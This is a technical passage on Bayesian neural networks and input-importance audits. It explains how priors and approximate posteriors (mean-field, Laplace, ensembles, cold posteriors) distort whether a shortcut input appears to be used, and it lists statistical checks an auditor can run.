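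In a linear model, averaging over the draws would remove the problem. Weights with mean zero cancel out, so the average prediction equals the MAP prediction, although the uncertainty around it grows. Hidden ReLU units prevent this cancellation because they turn negative totals into zero. If w has a standard normal distribution and the unit has no other input, a pixel value of t gives an average output of about 0.4t, compared with zero under the MAP solution.

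### Inputs that are always equal

An analyst can easily find and delete a dead pixel, but the same result holds for any exact linear dependence. Suppose the shortcut s equals the legitimate input c in every training case. A hidden unit with weights a and b on these inputs receives

a·s + b·c = [(a + b)/√2] · [(s + c)/√2] + [(a − b)/√2] · [(s − c)/√2]

The last factor is always zero in training, so (s − c)/√2 behaves like a dead pixel. If a and b have independent normal priors with mean zero and variance τ², then so do (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, and the lemma applies to the second of these. The data constrain the sum of the weights but leave their difference at its prior, however many cases there are. (If s and c are only highly correlated, more data will eventually narrow the difference, as in the regression example.)

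An importance score that depends on this difference therefore partly reflects the prior. For example, let r mark X-rays from a portable scanner that no hospital in the training data used, so r is always zero in training. Suppose the network is f = w·r + b·c and the data have fixed b at 1. The derivative norm of c is then 1, and that of r is w², whose posterior mean is the prior variance of w. If that variance is 1, r looks as important as c, but if it is 0.01, r looks only a hundredth as important. The MAP solution has w = 0, so the posterior draws rely on r even though the ordinarily trained network does not.

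When s equals c, the MAP solution sets a = b = 0.5, so it relies on s and is insensitive only to the difference between the two inputs. Raising s by 1 and lowering c by 1 leaves its output unchanged. In posterior draws with a prior variance of 1, however, the same change moves the output by a − b, which has a standard deviation of 1.41.

Training without a penalty gives a third result, because it leaves the difference between a and b at its starting value. A network that starts from a = −0.5 and b = 0.5 ends with a = 0 and b = 1, so it does not use the shortcut. Izmailov and colleagues note that weights on dead pixels also keep their initial values without a penalty, and found that networks with larger initial weights performed worse under most corruptions. For networks trained this way, the posterior for a − b would be accurate if the prior matched the distribution of starting weights. Most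 software starts from small weights, so a wide prior would exaggerate how much a − b varies between such networks.

Exact linear dependence is common in tabular data. If an insurer records sex in two columns, "male" and "female", the columns always add up to 1. If the two columns' weights and the hidden unit's constant term have independent normal priors of equal variance, a third of each weight's prior variance remains however much data the insurer has. A score that changes only one column is therefore partly arbitrary. Changing both columns together, as a real change in the record would, keeps the total at 1, and the data constrain the network's response to that change.

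Inputs are also linearly dependent whenever they outnumber the cases. The earlier mouse study had about 2,000 mice and 10,000 genetic markers, so a full posterior over a network's first layer would leave at least 8,000 directions at the prior for every hidden unit. This problem did not arise there because the posterior covered only the output weights. An auditor can check for it by computing the same importance score on networks drawn from the prior. If the scores have a similar distribution before and after training, the data have had little effect on the result.

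### Tests on corrupted images

Izmailov and colleagues tested their explanation by looking at *principal components*, which are directions in the input space ordered by how much the training images vary along them. The first-layer weights in the HMC draws had almost exactly the prior's distribution along the directions with the least variation, while the MAP solution's weights along those directions were close to zero. They then added noise to the test digits. Noise along the 50 directions with the least variation badly hurt the Bayesian average but hardly affected the MAP solution. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions with the most variation.

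They also compared accuracy on several kinds of corrupted digits. The next table gives results for a fully connected network, including results for a *mean-field* posterior, an approximation that takes little compute and treats the weights as independent.

| Test images | MAP solution | Mean-field posterior | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
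| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

Noise was especially damaging, as the explanation predicts, because it changes pixels independently and so breaks the linear relations among them. Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights to every patch of an image, so a single dead pixel does not matter, but they have the same problem if the pixels within all the patches are linearly dependent. Moving a digit sideways barely changes what the patches look like, and convolutional Bayesian networks performed well on images changed in this way.

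Some failures have causes other than linear dependence. On foggy or brightened digits, a convolutional Bayesian network with a heavier-tailed prior did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90 per cent accuracy. These corruptions raise the average pixel value, and their effect depends on the sum of the weights in each patch filter. A prior that favoured sums near zero greatly improved the results.

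The Bayesian average also did worse than the MAP solution on ordinary digits when there were few training images. With 50 images, its accuracy was 53.4 per cent, against 66.4 per cent for the MAP solution. With 1,000 images, both were about 90 per cent accurate. This fits the explanation, because 50 images of 784 pixels each leave hundreds of directions unconstrained.

### A shortcut in ten pixels

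Noise and fog are not shortcuts, because they carry no information about the label in training. In an appendix, Izmailov and colleagues used a version of MNIST in which ten pixels perfectly matched the digit's class in the training images but were inactive in the test images. A network that relied on those pixels would lose accuracy at test time.

| Method | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
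|---|---|---|
| MAP solution | 88.7% | 48.6% |
| Ensemble of MAP solutions | 88.7% | 73.0% |
| HMC, ordinary normal prior | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| HMC, prior aligned with the data | 87.0% | 64.4% |

In this test, the Bayesian average with an ordinary prior beat the MAP solution on both networks, by 16 points on the convolutional one. Unlike dead pixels, these ten pixels varied in training and predicted the label, so the data informed their weights. Averaging may also have helped, since the ensemble gained more on the convolutional network. The paper reports no repeats of the test and leaves a fuller analysis to later work.

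The result suggests that poor performance on corrupted images is not a reliable sign that a network relies on shortcuts. Better test accuracy also doesn't make an importance score reliable, because the average prediction over posterior draws can be accurate even when individual draws differ widely in how much they rely on the ten pixels versus the digit's shape.

### Why cruder methods often escape

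Many approximate methods are more robust to corruption than HMC, which Izmailov and colleagues attribute to these methods staying close to the MAP solution. An ensemble averages several MAP solutions, all of which have weights near zero along the unconstrained directions. SWAG builds its posterior from the last stages of ordinary training, by which time the penalty has shrunk those weights. Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off parts of a network that is close to a MAP solution.

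A mean-field posterior avoids this problem only in some cases. For a dead pixel, it can match the prior exactly, so it has the same problem as HMC. When s equals c, it can't be narrow in the sum of the two weights and wide in their difference, because that requires the weights to be correlated. It therefore understates the uncertainty about the difference, which makes its predictions more robust. A normal approximation that allowed any pattern of correlation would have the full problem.

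These methods predict better on corrupted images partly because they leave out uncertainty that the exact posterior contains. An auditor therefore cannot use robustness to corruption to judge whether a posterior is accurate enough for an importance score.

### A prior aligned with the data

Since the prior causes the problem, Izmailov and colleagues changed it. Their *EmpCov* prior (for "empirical covariance") gives the first-layer weights the distribution

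w ~ N(0, αΣ + εI)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. If the inputs have variance λ along some direction, the weights have a prior variance of αλ + ε along it. Where the inputs do not vary at all, only ε remains, so the weights stay close to zero. The prior uses the training inputs but not the labels.

The new prior improved accuracy on most corruptions and brought the Bayesian average roughly level with ensembles. For a convolutional network on noisy digits, accuracy rose from 32.7 to 58.3 per cent. The prior did not help with the ten-pixel shortcut. Izmailov and colleagues point out that those pixels account for much of the variation in the training images, so the prior allowed larger weights on them.

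Changing the prior has a much larger effect on an importance test. Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, observe that EmpCov is in some sense the opposite of the g-prior from Bayesian regression. The g-prior allows larger weights along directions where the inputs vary little. The table again uses f = a·s + b·c, with s = c, 10,000 training cases and labels generated from c alone. The variances of s, c and the noise are all 1, α = 1 and ε = 0.0001. Σ has no inverse here, so the table uses the inverse of Σ + εI for the g-prior.

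| Prior | Posterior mean of a | 95 per cent credible interval for a |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, variance 1 | 0.50 | −0.89 to 1.89 |
| EmpCov | 0.50 | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| g-prior | 0.50 | −138 to 139 |

All three posteriors fit the training data equally well. An auditor using EmpCov would conclude with great confidence that networks rely equally on s and c. With either of the other priors, the auditor would conclude that reliance on s could be anything from none to total. Because s and c are identical, the intervals would be the same if the labels came from s.

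The narrow interval describes networks trained with a penalty fairly well, since they end up near a = b = 0.5. It would be badly wrong for the network above that went from a = −0.5 and b = 0.5 to a = 0 and b = 1 when trained without a penalty, because a = 0 lies about 58 standard deviations from the EmpCov mean. An auditor who uses this prior therefore needs to know how the network was trained.

EmpCov also makes rare shortcuts harder to find. A yes/no marker that appears in 1 per cent of images has a variance of about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for one that appears in half of them, so the prior standard deviation of its weight is about a fifth as large. Rescaling every column to the same variance removes this difference, but not the shrinkage along directions where several columns cancel. Izmailov and colleagues give a similar example of digits written on patterned wallpaper. If the wallpaper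 varies more than the digits, the prior favours weights on the wallpaper.

Performance on ordinary test data does not help much in choosing between priors. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that a wide range of prior variances gave good accuracy on such data. Ordinary data provide no basis for choosing between priors along an exactly dependent direction.

### Later work

Wang and Aitchison reused the original HMC draws and confirmed that, without correction, the draws did worse than ensembles at every level of corruption. This supports the original analysis of the draws but does not independently replicate the sampling. Their remedy, ShiftMatch, does not change the prior. It transforms a batch of test inputs so that their correlations match those in the training data. This raised the accuracy of the HMC average by 24.6 per cent and that of ensembles by 12.4 per cent. In an audit, however,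 ShiftMatch would undo the intervention, because if s always equals c in training, it makes them equal again after the auditor has set them to different values.

Not all newer samplers show the same weakness. *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2025) reports good accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, but its method estimates gradients from small batches of data, so its success does not show that the exact posterior would do well. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, address the same problem of an input that stays constant in training by letting the prior depend on the new inputs as well. The model's uncertainty then grows when new cases vary in ways that the training data did not. With such a prior, a posterior importance score would depend on which test cases the auditor chose.

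*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) shows that when a network has more hidden units than it needs, the posterior over its weights never narrows to isolated points, even with unlimited data. This is a less serious problem for an audit than having s equal c in the training data. The weights remain uncertain because several units can split one unit's contribution without changing the function, so a score based on the network's outputs or derivatives would be unaffected. When s equals c, the remaining uncertainty affects how the network responds to inputs where s and c differ.

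Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that sampling is now practical for much larger networks. They say that sampling takes about as long as ordinary training once a chain has a good starting point. Their examples include an image classifier with 73 million weights and a language model with 8 billion, of which they sampled 218 million. They also defend the simple independent normal prior, mainly because networks that use it predict well. That is a good reason to use it for prediction, but it does not justify the results the prior gives along directions in which the training data do not vary.

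The samplers they favour often start from trained networks and mostly explore nearby weights. If penalised training has already moved the unconstrained weights close to zero, a short chain may not spread them out as widely as the prior, and the importance score would look more certain than it should. Sommer and Rügamer consider the usual convergence checks on weights uninformative for networks in which many weight settings compute the same function. The lemma allows a partial check because it gives the exact posterior for one kind of weight. An auditor can add a column of zeros to the training data and see whether the sampled weights on it follow the prior. If their spread is much narrower, the sampler has not fully explored the posterior.

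## What approximate posteriors do to the importance score

Analysts can calculate a posterior exactly for linear regression, but for most neural networks they need an approximation, commonly one of five kinds. A *mean-field* posterior treats the weights as independent. A *last-layer* posterior covers only the output weights. A *Laplace approximation* fits a normal distribution around the MAP solution. A *deep ensemble* is a set of networks trained from different starting points, and their spread approximates the posterior's. A *tempered* posterior is the ordinary posterior made narrower or wider.

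The regression example shows how much the choice matters. It has 100 cases, with a correlation of 0.99 between the shortcut s and the legitimate input c. The labels come from c alone. The table gives the result for a, the weight on s.

| Posterior | Mean of a | Standard deviation of a | 95 per cent interval for a | Standard deviation of a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.74 to 1.23 | 0.10 |
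| Mean-field | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Last-layer, hidden unit 0.9s + 0.1c | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.71 to 1.06 | 0.10 |
| Last-layer, hidden unit c | 0 | 0 | 0 only | 0.10 |
| Laplace, full covariance | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.74 to 1.23 | 0.10 |
| Laplace, diagonal covariance | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Deep ensemble, penalised training | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 only | 0 |
| Tempered, T = 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.44 | 0.02 |

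### Weights treated as independent

The usual way to fit a mean-field posterior is to search all distributions with independent weights for the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact posterior. *Statistical Inference in Mean-Field Variational Bayes* (2019) includes a proof of what this gives when the exact posterior is normal with precision matrix Λ. The means stay the same, and weight j gets the variance

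1/Λⱼⱼ

In the example, Λⱼⱼ is 101, so each standard deviation is √(1/101) ≈ 0.10 instead of 0.50. This is the standard deviation a would have if b were known. A wider independent distribution would include many pairs (a, b) whose sum is far from 1. The exact posterior almost rules out such pairs, so the divergence penalises them heavily.

The mean of a is now about 2.5 standard deviations from zero, so the unused shortcut looks significant. If we generate many datasets this way, the mean-field interval for a excludes zero in about 67 per cent of them, compared with 2 per cent for the exact interval. More data does not help, because the interval and the sampling error shrink together. With 10,000 cases, the figure for the mean-field interval is 78 per cent.

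The mean-field posterior also assigns too little probability to heavy reliance on s. The exact posterior gives a probability of 0.31 that a exceeds 0.5, but the mean-field posterior gives 0.006. A trained network with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 would fit the data well, but its value of a would be 6.6 standard deviations above the mean-field average.

The same 2019 paper measured this effect in a regression with 1,000 cases and ten inputs. The table below gives the average length of the 95 per cent interval for the fourth input's weight.

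| Correlation of neighbouring inputs | Sampling from the exact posterior | Mean-field | Reweighting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.123 |
| 0.5 | 0.139 | 0.108 | 0.137 |
| 0.95 | 0.168 | 0.039 | 0.168 |

The paper's reweighting method uses the fact that the mean-field means are accurate even though the spreads are not. It gives the cases random weights, refits the mean-field posterior, keeps only the means, and repeats this many times. With enough data, the spread of those means approximates the exact posterior's spread. In the example with s and c, 100 cases are too few. The means would have a standard deviation of about 0.36 instead of 0.50, because the prior pulls every refit towards the same values.

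This error affects each importance score differently. RATE measures how the other effects shift when one is set to zero. If the effects are the coefficients and all of them are independent, every divergence is zero and RATE is zero divided by zero. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Through Variable Importance* uses covariances as the effects. These stay correlated, so s gets the same RATE as under the exact posterior, 0.497, but this version hardly distinguishes s from c.

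Liu's rule is much more sensitive to the choice of posterior. It selects an input if the interval for the input's corrected derivative norm excludes zero. If the correction equals the weight's posterior variance, the rule would select the unused shortcut in fewer than 0.1 per cent of datasets with the exact posterior, but in about half with the mean-field posterior, which has a smaller variance.

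### Inclusion probabilities err the other way

Mean-field methods for variable selection treat the inclusion indicators as independent, which can hide the shortcut instead of exaggerating it. In the earlier selection example with a correlation of 0.99, the model almost always contained at least one of the two inputs. Independent indicators can reproduce this only if one input has an inclusion probability of almost 1. The best fit gives c that probability and s about 0.06, although the exact inclusion probability of s is 0.30.

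If s and c are identical, two fits are equally good. One gives c a probability of 1 and s a probability of 0.09, and the other swaps them. The starting values of the fitting procedure determine which input looks essential.

*Mean-field Variational Bayes for Sparse Probit Regression* (2026) reports that, in simulations with 1,000 inputs and 500 cases, mean-field inclusion probabilities were closer to 0 or 1 than those from sampling. The paper warns of overconfident decisions when inputs are highly correlated.

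The error is not always serious. *Variational Bayes for high-dimensional proportional hazards models with applications within gene expression* (2021) found that a variational posterior and sampling gave nearly identical means and selected similar variables, although the variational intervals contained the true non-zero effects slightly less often. In *Efficient inference for genetic association studies with multiple outcomes* (2016), the approximation was still good by one measure at a correlation of 0.75. The variance formula suggests why. For two inputs with correlation ρ and plenty of data, the mean-field standard deviation is √(1 − ρ²) times the exact one, so it is 66% of the exact value when ρ is 0.75 but 14% when ρ is 0.99.

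*Bayesian variable selection via collapsed importance-weighted variational inference over discrete model spaces* measures the error in an importance score directly, though for linear regression and not for networks. It keeps the independent indicators but changes the quantity that the fit maximises. The new objective draws N candidate models at a time and averages their weights, where a model's weight is its joint probability with the data divided by its probability under the approximation. This penalises an approximation that misses plausible models. Under the paper's conditions, the largest error in any inclusion probability is at most

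C·√(α + 1/(Nα))

where C is a constant and α is a setting between 0 and 1 that dampens extreme weights. If α shrinks like 1/√N, the bound shrinks like N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many draws. The actual error may fall faster.

The simulations used 50 datasets per setting, with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the standard objective put many inclusion probabilities near 0 or 1 where long sampling runs gave intermediate values. The new objective greatly reduced these errors. With 5,000 inputs, it raised the F1 score for finding the real effects by about 0.10.

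In the example, an approximation that treats the inclusion indicators as independent gets the joint probabilities wrong even if each input's inclusion probability is right. With the correct values of 0.304 and 0.740, the probability that the model contains neither s nor c would be 0.696 × 0.260 ≈ 0.18, when it should be practically zero. An auditor would miss the clearest finding, that at least one of the two inputs matters.

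Reweighting draws from the approximation can correct the joint probabilities if the draws include the plausible models often enough. The Pareto k̂ diagnostic indicates whether the weights are too uneven for this, and values up to 0.7 count as reliable. With 1,000 inputs, 16 per cent of the standard fits passed. With 5,000 inputs, none of the standard fits passed, but 50 to 68 per cent of fits with the new objective did. On a real dataset with 71 samples and 4,088 gene measurements, at most 8 of 50 fits passed under any method. The diagnostic concerns the reweighting, so a pass does not guarantee accurate inclusion probabilities.

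### A posterior over the last layer

A last-layer posterior keeps the hidden layers fixed, which limits the networks it can contain. Suppose the hidden layer has one unit, which outputs c. The network is then f = w·c, and every posterior draw has a = 0, even if s predicts the labels well. If the unit instead outputs 0.9s + 0.1c, every draw gives s nine times as much weight as c, and the interval for a runs from 0.71 to 1.06.

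Both posteriors come from the same 100 cases, but their intervals do not overlap. Each describes its own network correctly. An auditor can use such a posterior to check whether a deployed network relies on s, provided it uses that network's hidden layers. It does not show what other networks would do with the same data.

If the hidden layer instead keeps s and c in separate units, the output weights are a and b themselves, and an exact last-layer posterior is the same as the regression posterior. How much of the uncertainty about a the last-layer posterior captures therefore depends on what the hidden layers have kept. An auditor can check this by changing s alone and seeing whether the hidden activations change.

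Ish-Horowicz and colleagues' method fits the hidden layers and the output posterior together. Applying it from scratch therefore produces a new network, which may use s differently from the deployed one. An auditor of an existing network would have to freeze its hidden layers and fit only the output posterior. That posterior should allow correlated output weights, since a mean-field version would bring back the false positives in the case with separate units.

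### A normal distribution around one solution

A Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the MAP solution. The curvature of the log posterior at that solution gives the distribution's precision matrix. In linear regression with normal noise and a normal prior, the log posterior has the same curvature everywhere, so the approximation is exact.

The full precision matrix is too large for most networks because it has one entry for every pair of weights. A common approximation keeps only the diagonal. In the example, this gives each weight a variance of 1/101, the same as in the mean-field posterior, and the unused shortcut looks significant again.

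Even a full covariance matrix describes the posterior around one solution only. Suppose s and c are identical, and each reaches the output through three weights in a row:

a = u₁u₂u₃ and b = v₁v₂v₃

The smallest sum of squared weights that produces a is 3|a|^(2/3). When a + b = 1, the smallest total is 3 if the network uses one input and about 3.8 if it uses both equally. A penalty on squared weights therefore favours using a single input, and the posterior has separate peaks for networks that use s and networks that use c.

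Suppose every weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.3 and there are 10,000 cases. Under a Laplace approximation centred on a solution that uses *c*, the mean of *a* would be zero and its standard deviation about 0.03. By symmetry, half of the exact posterior consists of networks that rely more on *s* than on *c*, and the auditor using this approximation would miss all of them.

Izmailov and colleagues likewise expect that approximating the posterior with a single normal distribution misses a large space of good solutions. When they plotted slices through the posterior of their image classifier, draws from a single sampling run fell in what looked like three separate peaks.

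### Ensembles that agree

In the regression example, training with a penalty has one best solution, a = 0.25 and b = 0.75. If training runs long enough, every member of an ensemble reaches it, so the members agree perfectly about a. An ensemble trained without the penalty would also agree, but on a = 0 and b = 1. The agreement shows which solution each training procedure reaches, but not how well other values of a would fit.

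Similarly, deep networks can agree because training finds the easiest feature each time. In the earlier experiments with several equally predictive cues, all the architectures relied more on colour than on shape. The networks in an ensemble of these architectures would all rely on colour, even though a network that used shape would have fitted the training data equally well.

*Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) describes a related limitation of ensembles, which do not estimate the uncertainty around each solution they find. Unlike a Laplace approximation, an ensemble can capture different peaks of the posterior, but it represents each peak only by single points.

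Agreement is more useful if the question is about a network from the same training procedure. If all ten independently trained networks rely on s, an auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that at least 74 per cent of networks from that procedure do, because 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. This bound describes the training procedure, so it would not carry over to a different penalty or starting distribution.

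### Cold posteriors

Tempering raises the posterior to a power and rescales it so that it is still a probability distribution:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) · p(w)]^(1/T)

T is called the temperature. At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and a lower temperature gives a narrower, "cold" posterior. If the ordinary posterior is normal with mean μ and covariance Σ, taking the power 1/T multiplies the precision matrix by 1/T. The mean stays at μ and the covariance becomes TΣ, so for each weight

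(mean / standard deviation)² = μⱼ² / (T·Σⱼⱼ)

The squared signal-to-noise ratio is therefore 1/T times as large. For the shortcut, it is 0.24 at T = 1 and 6.1 at T = 0.04. The interval for a excludes zero at any temperature below about 0.063, although the data have not changed. A temperature of 0.04 has the same effect as counting every case 25 times and raising the prior to the 25th power.

Tempering also changes RATE under the full formula. With coefficients as effects, the score of s falls from 0.265 at T = 1 to 0.125 at T = 0.1. The simplified formula that Ish-Horowicz and colleagues use in practice gives 0.10 at every temperature, because tempering multiplies all the divergences by the same 1/T.

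Some researchers have argued that Bayesian networks need a cold posterior (T < 1) to predict well. Izmailov and colleagues found that T = 1 gave the best accuracy and likelihood on film reviews, and they attribute the earlier results favoring cold posteriors largely to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image. They accept that a lower temperature may be reasonable with augmentation because it makes the dataset look larger than it is. They also found that cooling made predictions more robust to noise. Choosing a temperature for any of these reasons also changes which inputs look significant, so an audit should report the results at T = 1 as well.

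### How far approximate posteriors are from near-exact ones

Izmailov and colleagues used their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws to test methods that need less computation on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They measured agreement, the share of images for which two methods predict the same class, and total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities. The table compares each method's predictions with the HMC average.

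| Method | Agreement, ordinary images | Agreement, corrupted images | Total variation, ordinary images | Total variation, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC run against the other two | 94.0% | 86.0% | 0.074 | 0.133 |
| Best sampler using small batches of data | 92.7% | 80.9% | 0.099 | 0.194 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 79.3% | 0.115 | 0.220 |
| Mean-field posterior | 88.8% | 75.5% | 0.136 | 0.245 |
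| Single network | 85.5% | 72.0% | 0.190 | 0.334 |

The mean-field posterior was further from HMC than the ensemble was, though many researchers do not consider the ensemble Bayesian. All the methods were much further from HMC on corrupted images, and even separate HMC runs disagreed on 14 per cent of them. The results on corrupted images matter more to an auditor because changing s alone also produces inputs unlike the training data.

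Two posteriors can make nearly the same predictions on ordinary images and still have very different distributions for a, so matching predictions are weak evidence that an importance score is accurate. Checks on the sampler have the same problem. R̂ compares the variance of draws pooled from several runs with the variance within each run, and a value near 1 suggests that the runs have explored the same region. For predictions, R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91 per cent of the values on CIFAR-10 and 98 per cent on film reviews. For the weights, R̂ was mostly small but sometimes very large. An auditor should calculate R̂ for the importance score itself, because R̂ for the predictions or individual weights does not show whether the runs agree about a.

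Predictive scores can also mislead, because a posterior can score well on test data without having the right width. In one comparison in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (2019), all but one of the approximations had less predictive variance than HMC, yet their test likelihoods were as good or better. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found that large ensembles of ordinary networks matched or beat ensembles of Bayesian networks on data like the training data. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) instead compared its methods with the published HMC results and found that ensembles whose members are themselves random came closer to HMC than ordinary ensembles.

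Sampling has since become much faster for small networks. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) train several networks and start a sampling run from each, with 50,000 steps for tuning and 10,000 for collecting draws. On a protein dataset, sampling took 19.5 minutes, compared with 153 minutes for a similar ensemble based on a self-tuning version of HMC. Their prediction errors were almost the same, at 0.702 and 0.703, compared with 0.742 for an ordinary ensemble.

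The largest network in those tests had about 106,000 weights. The method also omits the correction step that removes the error from moving in finite steps, and controls that error through the step size instead. Sommer and colleagues judged the samplers by their predictions and by how well the runs mixed. An audit would still require comparing the posteriors of a score such as a² under the two samplers.

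Each step of that method uses the whole dataset, so it only works for fairly small datasets. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) develops versions that use small batches. HMC remains the standard of comparison, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) compares both variational methods and ensembles against it.

### Checks an auditor can run

As a quick first check, the auditor can compute a Laplace approximation twice, once with the full covariance matrix and once with only the diagonal of the precision matrix, using just the last layer if the network is too large. In the example, the two standard deviations for *a* differ by a factor of five, which shows that the result depends on how the method handles correlation. Agreement between approximations is less informative, because the mean-field and diagonal Laplace posteriors agree exactly in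 the example and both are wrong.

Auditors can also add an input that they know is irrelevant and see how often the method selects it. This decoy has to be as strongly correlated with c as s is. If the auditor adds a column of independent random numbers, the mean-field interval excludes zero in about 5 per cent of datasets, and the method appears to work. If the auditor replaces s with a decoy that has a correlation of 0.99 with c, the figure is 67 per cent. To make such a decoy, the auditor can mix c with random noise:

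decoy = 0.99·c + 0.14·noise

where c and the noise both have variance 1. The auditor should repeat this with new noise and fresh samples of cases, because a single decoy could pass by luck. The check measures false positives about what generates the labels, and a trained network may still rely on the decoy.

If a posterior is supposed to describe trained networks, an auditor can check it directly by training perhaps 20 networks in the same way as the deployed one, measuring a in each by changing s alone, and comparing these values with the posterior. If many values fall outside the 95 per cent interval, the posterior is too narrow or in the wrong place. If they lie close together in the middle of a wide interval, the data allow more variation than the training procedure produces. Starting points, the order of the data and the sample of cases should each vary between runs if they could have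 varied for the deployed network.

Another check combines deletion with retraining. Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, compare two ways of removing an input. The first replaces the input with its average in the trained model, and the second retrains the model without it. For a correctly fitted linear model with two inputs of variance 1 and correlation ρ, the resulting increases in squared error for an input with weight β are

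β² with the average, and β²(1 − ρ²) after retraining

At a correlation of 0.99, the first is about 50 times the second. Gao and colleagues regard the first as an overestimate because they want to know how much an input matters for the outcome. They also note that the first is better for measuring an input's effect on the model, which is what an auditor needs.

For a network with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, replacing s with its average raises the squared error from 1.02 to 1.81. Retraining without s brings the error to about 1.00 if there is enough data. So this network relies on s, but an equally accurate network could do without it. Retraining a large network for every suspect input takes a lot of compute, so Gao and colleagues approximate it. They treat the network as linear in its weights near the trained solution, then solve a penalised regression for the change in weights that best makes up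 for the missing input.

A final check compares the importance ranking with the effect of direct interventions. Ish-Horowicz and colleagues did this for their network that told handwritten zeros from ones in images cropped to 324 pixels. They shuffled progressively more pixels among the test images, starting with the top-ranked ones, and recorded how fast accuracy fell. A ranking that reflects what the network uses should produce a steep fall. All the methods beat a random order, but the gradient-based rankings produced a steeper fall than RATE. Part of this difference could arise because RATE with covariances gives high ranks to unused pixels that are correlated with useful ones, and shuffling unused pixels doesn't affect the network's output.
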